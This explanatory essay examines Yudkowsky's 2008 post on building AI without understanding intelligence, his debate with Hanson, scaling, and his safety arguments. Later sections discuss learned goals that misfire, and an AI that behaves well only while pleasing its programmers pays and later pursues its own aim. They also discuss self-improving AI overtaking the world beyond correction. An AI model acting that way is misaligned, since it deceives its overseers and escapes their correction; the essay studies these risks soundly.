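# Yudkowsky's "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" and the danger of building AI one does not understand

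## The 2008 post and its argument

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* is a short post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 7 December 2008. In it he argues against the hope of building artificial intelligence without first finding out how intelligence works. He claims that people who do not understand intelligence have no good grounds to expect to succeed in making it (the building claim), and that if they somehow succeeded anyway, they would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome (the safety claim). The two claims are easy to confuse, and nearly all of the post concerns the first.

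### The debate with Hanson

The post is part of a long public argument with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked at a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his main concern was "Friendly AI", his name for a powerful AI designed so that its goals reliably benefit people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange in 62 chapters, and the post is the forty-fifth. "Foom" was their word for the disputed event, in which an AI improves its own abilities so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world.

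Hanson opened in November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and plans to continue until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. He then cited Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, hoping that better tools would help it make better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without overtaking anybody. Yudkowsky thought AI would be different. Hanson understood him to fear that a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world within a few weeks.

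Much then depended on what progress in AI consists of. If a few deep insights make most of the difference, one project might find them and get far ahead, whereas many developers will probably advance together if AI systems improve mainly by accumulating knowledge and detail. In a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book dated 8 December, Yudkowsky writes that he had exhausted himself the previous day, the day of the post, over how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. The post therefore bears directly on their disagreement, though it never mentions foom. In it, Yudkowsky also attacks two approaches that Hanson viewed sympathetically. Hanson had written a post praising Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts, and he preferred a future in which people copy human brains into computers.

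These methods were not new. GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned AI", is the attempt to build intelligence from hand-written symbols and logical rules. For example, a programmer enters that Socrates is human and that all humans are mortal, and the program derives that Socrates is mortal. Connectionism, the rival school, sought intelligence in neural networks, which are programs made of simple units that loosely resemble brain cells. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts automatically. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 was an early neural network. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that it could not learn even the rule "one or the other but not both", and interest collapsed for years. Interest revived with backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the network's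 error. Evolutionary search is cruder. It varies programs at random and keeps those that score best on a test. By 2008 none of these methods had produced anything like general intelligence.

### The dialogue and the five proposals

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* begins with a conversation Yudkowsky remembers having with a man outside the field, though he adds that AI professionals have said parts of it to him too. The man asks whether he uses neural networks, and Yudkowsky says emphatically that he does not. The man replies that they are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky answers that it is bad not to know how your AI works. He argues that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about the person who is ignorant, so it cannot be what makes the networks work.

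This refutes the idea that neural networks work well *because* nobody understands them. It does not refute the man's simpler observation that they solve problems *although* nobody understands them, and Yudkowsky does not return to that observation.

The man tries again, saying that intelligence is too hard to understand, so somebody has to find a way to build it without understanding it. Yudkowsky replies that even if you could, you would be unable to predict any good result, and for all you knew the AI would "go out and slaughter orphans". The man then suggests duplicating the brain neuron by neuron, since humans are the only systems we know to be intelligent. Yudkowsky compares this to building a flying machine when all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it. The builder needs the concept of lift, which explains how a thing can fly without being just like a bird. When the man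 realizes that Yudkowsky wants to understand intelligence, he is aghast and tells Yudkowsky that he will never do it.

Yudkowsky calls this a clash of cultures, and he holds the field responsible for the man's side of it. Factions that agreed on little else had for a long time tried to build AI without understanding intelligence, and the public had picked up the habit. He gives five examples:

1. Calculate how many operations the human brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
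2. Wait for the Internet to become so huge and complex that intelligence emerges from it. (He says this comes up in half of his interviews.)
3. Program a very large number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about them.
4. Scan or section the human brain finely enough to duplicate it part by part.
5. Get hold of a really huge amount of computing power and evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved the brain.

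Yudkowsky says all these plans let people believe they can build AI without understanding exactly how intelligence works. The plans to match the brain's speed, copy the brain and rerun evolution rely on an existence proof, since each uses the one amount of computing power, the one example or the one method that we know to be enough. The plans for the Internet and for common-sense facts rely on emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack.

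Yudkowsky had explained his objection to appeals to emergence a few months earlier, in *Dreams of AI Design*. He argues that someone who says contemplation emerges from a network of many simple neurons has linked the two without explaining how either works. To predict what the contemplative machine will do, they still have to imagine a contemplative human. Yudkowsky's test for an AI design is whether its author can explain what it will do, and why, without referring to humans. He remarks that a plane would fly just as well if birds had never existed.

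Nearly the same proposals had appeared a year before in *Artificial Addition*, his parable about people who add by instinct without knowing how. Their calculators store sums that experts have typed in, for numbers up to a hundred, and return an error for anything larger. People propose storing more facts, letting evolution find the answer, waiting for a computer as powerful as the brain, scanning the neurons that do the adding, or training a neural network without ever finding out how it adds. These proposals look silly to a reader who learned at school how to carry a digit. But the parable works because addition has a short rule behind it, and Hanson questioned whether intelligence has one too in his reply to the 2008 post.

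### Ignorance that passes for knowledge

Yudkowsky thinks people turn to such plans because intelligence seems to them beyond understanding. He attributes that impression to the mind projection fallacy, which is treating one's own ignorance about a thing as a property of the thing itself. The term comes from E. T. Jaynes, who, as Yudkowsky explains in *Mind Projection Fallacy*, worried most about people who treat probabilities as properties of objects. A wiki entry with the same title, *Mind projection fallacy*, gives a simple example. If a coin has landed and you have not looked at it, you are right to give heads a 50% chance, but the uncertainty is in you, because the coin is already either heads or tails.

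Yudkowsky took the dialogue's line about ignorance from his essay *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, which gives a grander example. Lord Kelvin, one of the great nineteenth-century physicists, held that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond" any scientific inquiry yet begun. On Yudkowsky's reading, Kelvin mistook a gap in what people knew about living things for a special feature of those things. Biochemistry later filled the gap.

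The same happens with AI, he argues in the post. People who don't understand how intelligence works come to feel that they *know* it is chaotic and intractable, when they should be thinking "I am ignorant." This is logically right, but ignorance is also no evidence that a compact theory of intelligence exists. One of the first commenters told him that not every problem has to yield to insight. Yudkowsky bases his optimism on history, since stars, chemistry and life were all once mysterious.

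Yudkowsky objects to plans for AI that rely on sheer quantity instead of an explanation. He describes this as imagining that you hit the AI problem with "a really big rock". Someone he knows insists that AI will cost a quadrillion dollars, that we will have it as soon as we are willing to spend that much, and that we can't get it for less, but doesn't explain what the money would do. Other plans rely in the same way on operations per second, the size of the Internet or the number of stored facts.

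Yudkowsky's main historical comparison is alchemy. He supposes that most alchemists did not lament their ignorance of chemistry, because they did not know there was such a thing to know. They memorised what they could do with acid and complained that the Philosopher's Stone, which was supposed to yield gold, was very hard to make. Once scientists gained insight into chemistry, the work became much easier and they had a better idea of which goals were out of reach. He writes that without insight everything is "difficult and tedious and annoying", though humans still do better than blind evolution.

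Yudkowsky criticizes the connectionists most harshly. For years these "New Connectionists", as he calls them, had complained that GOFAI was not parallel, fuzzy or emergent enough. Yet they never made what he regards as the real objection, that GOFAI researchers could not explain, step by step, how logical deductions would produce intelligence. They could not safely raise it, because they had no answer to the same question about neural networks. It is hard to judge from the post how fair this is, since Yudkowsky does not name or quote any connectionists. Minsky sided with neither camp in his 1991 article *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, and his complaint there was close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's. He wrote that a scientific education conditions people to expect a simple, compact explanation of everything, including intelligence.

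### What Yudkowsky concedes

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says it is "not necessarily false" that one can build AI without understanding intelligence. He expects two of his five examples, copying the brain and rerunning evolution, to work eventually, given enough time and resources, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. He does not explain why he singles out these two. Presumably it is because each repeats something that has already produced intelligence once, so a faithful enough repetition has to succeed whether or not anyone understands it.

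He makes no such concession for the proposal to run neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain, but he does not say outright that it would fail. Of the five proposals, this one is the closest to how today's leading AI models were developed.

The concession was soon forgotten. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* reposted the essay for discussion with the community wiki's summary that anyone who wants to make actual progress must truly understand what they are trying to make. A reader objected that machine learning routinely produces working algorithms that people don't understand. The objection is fair against the summary but weaker against the post itself, whose claim about building AI concerns what people are entitled to expect. Yudkowsky writes that the GOFAI researchers "had no right to expect their AIs to work in the first place", since they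 could not have explained the link between their rules and intelligence in any more detail than an alchemist could have explained his recipe. A single AI that worked by luck would not refute this claim, just as winning at roulette does not show that the gambler had a right to expect the win.

Yudkowsky's own concession is a bigger problem for his argument. A person who expects a faithful copy of a brain to think has good grounds but no theory of intelligence, so understanding cannot be the only thing that justifies such an expectation. Yudkowsky does not discuss what else might justify it, such as a long record of steady improvement. He falls back on the point that even a shortcut that would work in principle gives people bad habits of thought as soon as they start looking for it.

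### The safety claim, and what "understanding" means

Yudkowsky makes the safety claim in two sentences, the ones that end with the orphans, along with a dark remark that he has learned enough to know what happens if he tries to build AI with gaps in his understanding. He doesn't argue for the claim in the post, but he does in other writings, such as his 2008 book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. He begins with "Even if you could do that", so the safety claim does not depend on the building claim, and it becomes more urgent if the building claim proves too pessimistic. It applies equally to a neural network and to a mind that evolved on the Moon-sized computer. Taken literally, the claim is only that the builder cannot predict a good outcome, which is weaker than predicting a bad one.

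Both claims turn on the word "understanding", which can stand for at least three different things here.

A theory of intelligence would explain what thinking consists of and why certain operations produce it. In *Dreams of AI Design* Yudkowsky points to some finished pieces of one. People can go round in circles about how evidence "justifies" a belief. Bayes's theorem turns the matter into arithmetic:

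P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H|E) is the probability of a hypothesis H given the evidence E, P(E|H) is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H) and P(E) are the probabilities of each beforehand. Suppose burglars come on one night in a thousand and always set off the alarm, which also sounds on 1% of the other nights. When it sounds, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1% to about 9%. If you then hear of an earthquake that would have set off the alarm anyway, the probability falls back to 0.1%. Yudkowsky takes the example of the alarm and the earthquake from the computer scientist Judea Pearl; the numbers are only for illustration. Someone who knows this can write a program that weighs evidence and can explain beforehand why it should do so correctly. Yudkowsky admits that this is only a first step, as the theorem doesn't explain where hypotheses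 come from.

Someone can know how a training method works without knowing why it would produce intelligence. Anyone who programs backpropagation can follow each step and explain why the error goes down, but may still have no idea why a network with a low error should be intelligent.

Another kind of knowledge is knowing what a particular trained network does, which the man in the dialogue says nobody knows. Anyone can read the weights as a long list of numbers, but it is hard to say what they compute. The field of interpretability now works on that problem. An online guide to alignment (the effort to make an AI pursue what its developers or users intend) connects this kind of knowledge to safety in its entry on the *Understandability principle*, according to which developers have a better chance of aligning an AI if they know more about its internal workings.

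The dialogue moves from knowledge of a particular system ("how your AI works") to a theory of intelligence, without any sign of the change. In the rest of the post, Yudkowsky plainly demands the theory. The question the connectionists did not ask is about that theory, and chemistry and aerodynamics stand for it in his comparisons.

The post is less clear about how complete the theory must be. The best clue is an exchange in the comments, where Jed Harris objected that AI researchers had mostly "grown out" of the ideas Yudkowsky attacked and had turned to statistical learning, which extracts regularities from data. Yudkowsky largely agreed, though he thought the older ways survived in the start-ups and projects that set out to build "true AI". He liked that practitioners of statistical learning can often say, in the abstract, what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. This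 fairly modest standard requires people to know in advance why a method should work on a certain kind of problem, but not to decipher the finished network's weights. Meeting it might be enough to justify expecting success, but to predict what a particular AI will do once it is running, its builders would also need to know what it had learned.

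## Whether powerful AI can be built without understanding intelligence

Apart from the comparisons with flight and alchemy, Yudkowsky's evidence for his claim about building AI without understanding intelligence is that decades of promises of "real AI" had failed. He infers that hopes not based on insight tend to be unjustified.

A lack of insight may not have caused the failures. Slow computers could also have caused them, and in 2008 nobody had the hardware to tell the two explanations apart. Plans that put insight first had failed too, including one of Yudkowsky's own. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that in 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to develop an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky has since disavowed his work from before 2003.

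### What the builders of aeroplanes and steam engines knew

In the post's dialogue, Yudkowsky says that someone who wants to build a flying machine needs a concept of lift, and the early history of aviation supports him. George Cayley, an English engineer, had such a concept by 1799, when he sketched an aircraft with fixed wings to hold it up and a separate mechanism to push it forward. Birds use their wings for both, so nobody could have got this idea just by copying a bird.

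The Wright brothers, a century later, worked with a formula and tables of measurements:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift, S the area of the wing, V its speed through the air, k a constant for the pressure of air, and C a number that experimenters had measured for each wing shape and angle. The formula does not explain why a curved wing produces lift. In 1901 the brothers' glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They tested well over a hundred small wings in a homemade wind tunnel and concluded from their own measurements that k was about 0.0033, not the accepted 0.005. That correction alone lowers the predicted lift by a third. Their powered aircraft flew in December 1903. The brothers did not use the modern theory of lift, which mathematicians in Germany and Russia were only beginning to work out. They had good reason to expect their machine to fly, based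 mostly on measurements.

Steam engines are a harder case for Yudkowsky. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and thermodynamics dates from the middle of the nineteenth century. Newcomen knew that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum and that the atmosphere will then push a piston into it, but he had no theory of heat. Thermodynamics later let engineers calculate that an engine turns at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures of the hot and cold sides. With steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, the limit is about 21%, whatever the mechanism. This history fits Yudkowsky's remark that insight gives people a better idea of what they can and can't do, but not the idea that they must have the insight first.

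Alchemy suits Yudkowsky's argument better, but partly because the alchemists' methods could not have turned lead into gold. Unlike AI researchers, who have the brain as an example of intelligence, the alchemists had never seen their goal achieved. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of how far trial and error can get when the goal is reachable.

### A few insights or a mass of details

In a comment on the post, as printed in his and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson warned against overrating insight, because some systems "can just be a mass of details" and can be mastered only by mastering those details. He said anyone relying on powerful insights has to ask how many AI would need and how often they come, and he thought the record so far was not encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a different question from whether people are likely to find them in reasonable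 time.

He was right about the logic, but the distinction also helps Hanson's case, because a compact theory of intelligence could exist and still be discovered long after somebody had built AI without it.

Hanson took the point further in "Wrapping Up", a post from the same day. He divides an AI system into its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its content, the many small modular pieces. Twenty deep architectural insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million, but Hanson thought this nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world. He also saw no sign of such a series in AI research, where he found "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts" in systems that had too little content.

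Yudkowsky put the number of missing insights at about ten, and perhaps only one or two, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a later attempt to score both men's predictions. One of his reasons was that a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the volume of a human's, yet four chimpanzees together can't match one human, so he thought most of the difference must lie in the brain's design. Another was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. Hanson thought the gap between the species came from content, in the form of the culture that humans accumulated over a million years once they had language. He has kept to this view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he attributes language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain and says that intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general.

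The comparison with chimpanzees can't settle the matter, because humans and chimpanzees differ in both brains and culture. The small genome is better evidence that the starting design is compact, but it is not evidence that an adult's knowledge is compact or that researchers can guess the design.

### Sutton's case for computation

In 2012, the reader who objected that machine learning already produced working algorithms nobody understood was talking about particular tasks. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards for success), made a similar but more general argument. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power are eventually the most effective, by a large margin.

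Sutton argues that in each of his examples, built-in human knowledge helped at first, then held progress back. In chess, many researchers tried to program in what people understand about the game, and were dismayed when a machine relying on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to program in ideas about edges and shapes, but later replaced them with neural networks.

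Sutton agrees with Hanson that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. But he wants people to build in only the methods for finding complexity and let the computer do the finding, rather than collect those contents piece by piece, as Cyc's builders did. He identifies two such methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. This partly answers Yudkowsky's joke about hitting the problem with a really big rock. More computing power won't help a method that can't use it, but there is reason to expect that it will improve search and learning.

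Sutton's argument leaves more room for insight than its title suggests. He notes that neural networks for vision still build in convolution, which means looking for the same patterns everywhere in an image. Researchers had to come up with that idea. A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successes had all taken a good deal of human ingenuity. Sutton's examples also compare methods that rely on computation with methods that rely on human knowledge of a particular subject. None of them tested a theory of intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense, because nobody had one.

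### What became of the first proposal

The first of Yudkowsky's five proposals was to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best neural networks on it. Something close to this happened. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition network. Running it on graphics chips let its creators make it far larger than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months.

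A rough calculation shows how the amounts compare. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person of thirty has used:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 500 times as many. It also estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, it grows 500-fold in a little under four years.

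The brain figure is very uncertain. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the brain needs more than 10²¹ operations per second, but at that rate the thirty-year total would be 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times as many as Grok 4's training used. The calculation also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain its starting structure. Still, on Carlsmith's central estimate, the people who wanted to match the brain had roughly the right scale in mind, and Yudkowsky's was too small. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer of the day, or maybe one from 1996.

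However, the proposal was wrong about speed. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so by Carlsmith's estimate anyone who owns one has already matched the brain's computing speed. A network on that chip can do nothing useful until it is trained, and the proposal left out both the training and what to train on.

Developers of language models first train a network to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the right words more probable. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding the model when a program it writes runs correctly. Most of these networks are transformers, a 2017 design that can draw on every earlier word in the passage when processing each word. The transformer was an insight into how to train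 large networks efficiently, but it did not come with a theory of what thinking consists of.

Neither debater foresaw this. The day before Yudkowsky's post, Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, which is close to a description of a language model. He had also expected AI that could use Cyc's hand-entered facts to come well before AI that could use ordinary human writing, but the reverse happened. In his defence, human writing is not very raw. When Yudkowsky pressed him in the comments with the example of a baby, Hanson said that AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and training on the world's text does this. Yudkowsky said in the same exchange that the first system could not leave out Bayes's theorem, causal graphs or basic logic. He meant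 that it had to behave in accordance with them, even if it did not contain the formulas. A trained network may well do so to some extent, but its programmers didn't put that behaviour in.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight edge. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end, and probably right that AI would come before copied brains. Hanson was right that developers would settle on similar designs and that an improvement in one system would help others, and his view better fits the importance of computing power. Whether progress takes a few insights or many depends on what one counts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3, which seems closer to Hanson's view. But one fairly simple design now handles an enormous range of tasks, which seems closer to Yudkowsky's.

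### What the systems can do

By late 2026 these methods had produced powerful AI by most standards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour on METR's mostly software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

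The models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when a computer can't check whether an answer is good.

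In mathematics, powerful AI can be built without understanding intelligence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. Alpöge did not publish a version for human readers. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, his attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages. People who could not explain in detail how Claude reasons therefore used it to obtain a correct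 proof that they could not explain either.

Anyone who took the post to predict that powerful AI would have to wait for a theory of intelligence was therefore wrong. Yudkowsky's actual claim was about what people had a right to expect, and it holds up better as a judgment on 2008. Neural networks had then had little success beyond tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, and anyone who confidently promised general intelligence from them was mostly guessing. But his general rule that hopes without insight tend to be unjustified seems too strong. Once developers had watched networks improve steadily with more computation and data for several years, they had good reason to expect further improvement. Like the Wright brothers, they had reliable measurements but no deep theory.

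### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In another post from 2008, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky complained that people still advertised neural networks as a revolutionary idea even though they had failed to produce real AI for thirty years. He added that this alone didn't justify any particular conclusion. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to general AI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the approach would go. Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and he said yes. In a TED talk the same year, he predicted that companies would at some point produce something smarter than humanity without understanding it, after perhaps "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers".

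Yudkowsky has conceded less on computing power. He told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that recent results needed so much of it because of the researchers' cognitive limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He could be right, since nobody has shown that a human-level mind can't run on a desktop from 2008. But a forecast also has to account for what real researchers are likely to find, and Yudkowsky himself had told Hanson to treat that as a separate question.

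Garfinkel counts the neglect of computing power among Yudkowsky's overconfident forecasts. He suspects that Yudkowsky was thinking of AI as something people write, like ordinary software, rather than train. His main evidence is Yudkowsky's picture of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds some deep insights and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel presents the quotation as part of the 2008 debate, but Yudkowsky said it in June 2011, at a live debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, and credited the phrase to somebody else. The mistake barely weakens the criticism, since Yudkowsky's remark about desktop computers does come from 2008. A bigger problem is that Garfinkel, as he acknowledges, deliberately chose unflattering examples, so they can't show how good Yudkowsky's forecasts were overall.

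The writer Gwern Branwen, an early believer in scaling up neural networks, has defended Yudkowsky. He says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work. Yudkowsky's chief objection was that they were black boxes, and so extremely hard to make safe enough to trust with great power. Gwern thinks Yudkowsky was wrong about the timing, as was nearly everyone else who looked at the unimpressive networks of 2008. He names one exception, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, but thinks even Legg was right partly for the wrong reasons.

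This is fair to Yudkowsky's position as a whole, but a little generous to the post, where he accepts only copying the brain and rerunning evolution as methods that would eventually work. A critic who calls himself a "connectivist" gave Gwern the sharper answer that saying other approaches would have been safer hardly helps if none of them had a chance of working. We still don't know whether any of them did, because nobody has built a comparably capable AI in any other way.

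## Why Yudkowsky thought AI built without understanding would be dangerous

Yudkowsky (2006) had argued for the safety claim at length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter that Oxford University Press published two years later. There he accepts more readily than in the post that people might build AI without understanding it. He suggests that researchers need some minimum level of understanding to build AI, and that this minimum falls as computers improve. Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced human intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error with no understanding at all. But he sees no obvious reason why faster computers would help anyone make an AI friendly. He fears that people will build AI but fail to make it friendly, and he thinks better hardware makes this easier.

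### Methods that work but can't be trusted

No procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they can understand. Yudkowsky wanted AI developers to work the same way. He argued that they only have to find one design whose good effects they have grounds to predict, without having to predict what every possible AI would do. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will carry thirty tons.

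Yudkowsky thought the most powerful methods of the time were unsuited to this. Neural networks are opaque, so users have no idea how the networks reach decisions, and he thought this would be hard to change. Evolutionary search usually produces code that does what the programmer asked in the circumstances tested, but the code may also "do something else on the side".

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, picked at random from the situations the AI will face, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing every test is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than 0.3%. For an AI that acts a million times a day, this could still mean almost 3,000 failures a day. If the AI later meets situations unlike the tests, the calculation gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

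Yudkowsky also expected a powerful AI to improve itself by rewriting its own code again and again, an idea that Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1965. In that case the AI's goal has to survive every rewrite. As an illustration, suppose each rewrite preserves the goal with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that the goal survives 100 rewrites is:

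0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To raise this probability to 0.99, each rewrite would have to be 99.99% reliable. Real rewrites would not be independent, because a single method of checking could protect or spoil all of them, depending on whether it was sound. Yudkowsky hoped for a sound method. He thought an AI would not want to change its goal, just as he would not swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, but that it might change the goal by mistake. Engineers already used computers to check proofs that chips with 155 million transistors would work, and he thought an AI might check its own rewrites in a similar way. Such checking only helps if somebody can state precisely what the rewrites have to preserve, which is hard for a neural network.

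For these reasons, Yudkowsky denied that developers could finish a design and add safety afterwards. In his "nightmare scenario", the world has a catalogue of mature, powerful and public AI methods that together produce unfriendly AI but cannot be used to build Friendly AI unless researchers redo thirty years of work. He compared this to the Y2K problem, where programmers had failed to foresee what later software would need and the repairs were very expensive.

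Much of that scenario has come true, since deep learning is mature and powerful and researchers have published a good deal of it. People now disagree about whether it can produce a friendly AI. Yudkowsky's 2006 reason for thinking opaque methods couldn't do so depended heavily on his requirement that the AI preserve its goal precisely through repeated self-improvement. Someone who requires less may find such methods acceptable.

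### The tanks and the smiling faces

His best-known example of the danger is a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. They had kept back another 100 photographs for testing, and the network classified all of them correctly, which by the same formula as before put its error rate below about 3%. But in the Pentagon's own tests the network did no better than chance, with an error rate of about 50%. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

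Yudkowsky warned that the tank story might be apocryphal, and it probably is. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collects many contradictory versions and suggests they go back to a speculative question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Gwern thinks this kind of error is real but that the story exaggerates it. Marvin Minsky's anecdote about a similar error is better evidence, because Minsky spotted the error himself. A friend of his in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from those of music students, and it did so using the notes in one corner of the page.

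In the chapter, Yudkowsky applies the lesson to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with that motive would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

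In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. Hibbard argued that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

In a June 2006 email, Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is easy, but classifying them the way a particular person wants is a different problem. Any network can detect that a smiley and a face are different images. Whether both count as smiles depends on what the person who labelled the training examples had in mind, and those examples may fit either answer. He wrote that a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks if trained on the same photographs.

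He made the point mathematically in *Magical Categories*, a post from August 2008. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into those that fit and those that don't, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of 2^65,536. Any realistic set of examples is consistent with an enormous number of these concepts. The learner's own tendencies determine which one it adopts, and those tendencies may not match the user's.

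This argument is weaker than it seems, because a learning method doesn't choose among those concepts at random. If its tendencies are close enough to ours, the number of strange alternatives hardly matters. Hibbard made a similar point in an email three days after Yudkowsky's. People constantly rely on agreeing about what things are, and he argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify things as people do if its training rewards it for agreeing with them. He did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so making it "more likely" was about the best anyone could do.

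Hibbard was right that an intelligent machine can learn what people mean by a smile. But his argument assumes that the machine would aim at real agreement rather than at whatever produced the reward in training. Yudkowsky's last objection in *Magical Categories* is that even an AI with exactly Hibbard's concept of a smile could have the wrong goal. It might behave well while pleasing its programmers was the only way to get smiles, and later fix people's faces into permanent ones.

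### From an unpredictable outcome to a bad one

Yudkowsky needs three more premises to conclude that builders should expect a bad outcome, rather than just an unpredictable one: few of the goals an AI might acquire are good for people, the AI will become very powerful, and nobody will be able to correct mistakes afterwards. In the chapter, he warns against arguing that an AI would wipe out humanity because it could. He calls this the "Giant Cheesecake" fallacy, after the argument that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them.

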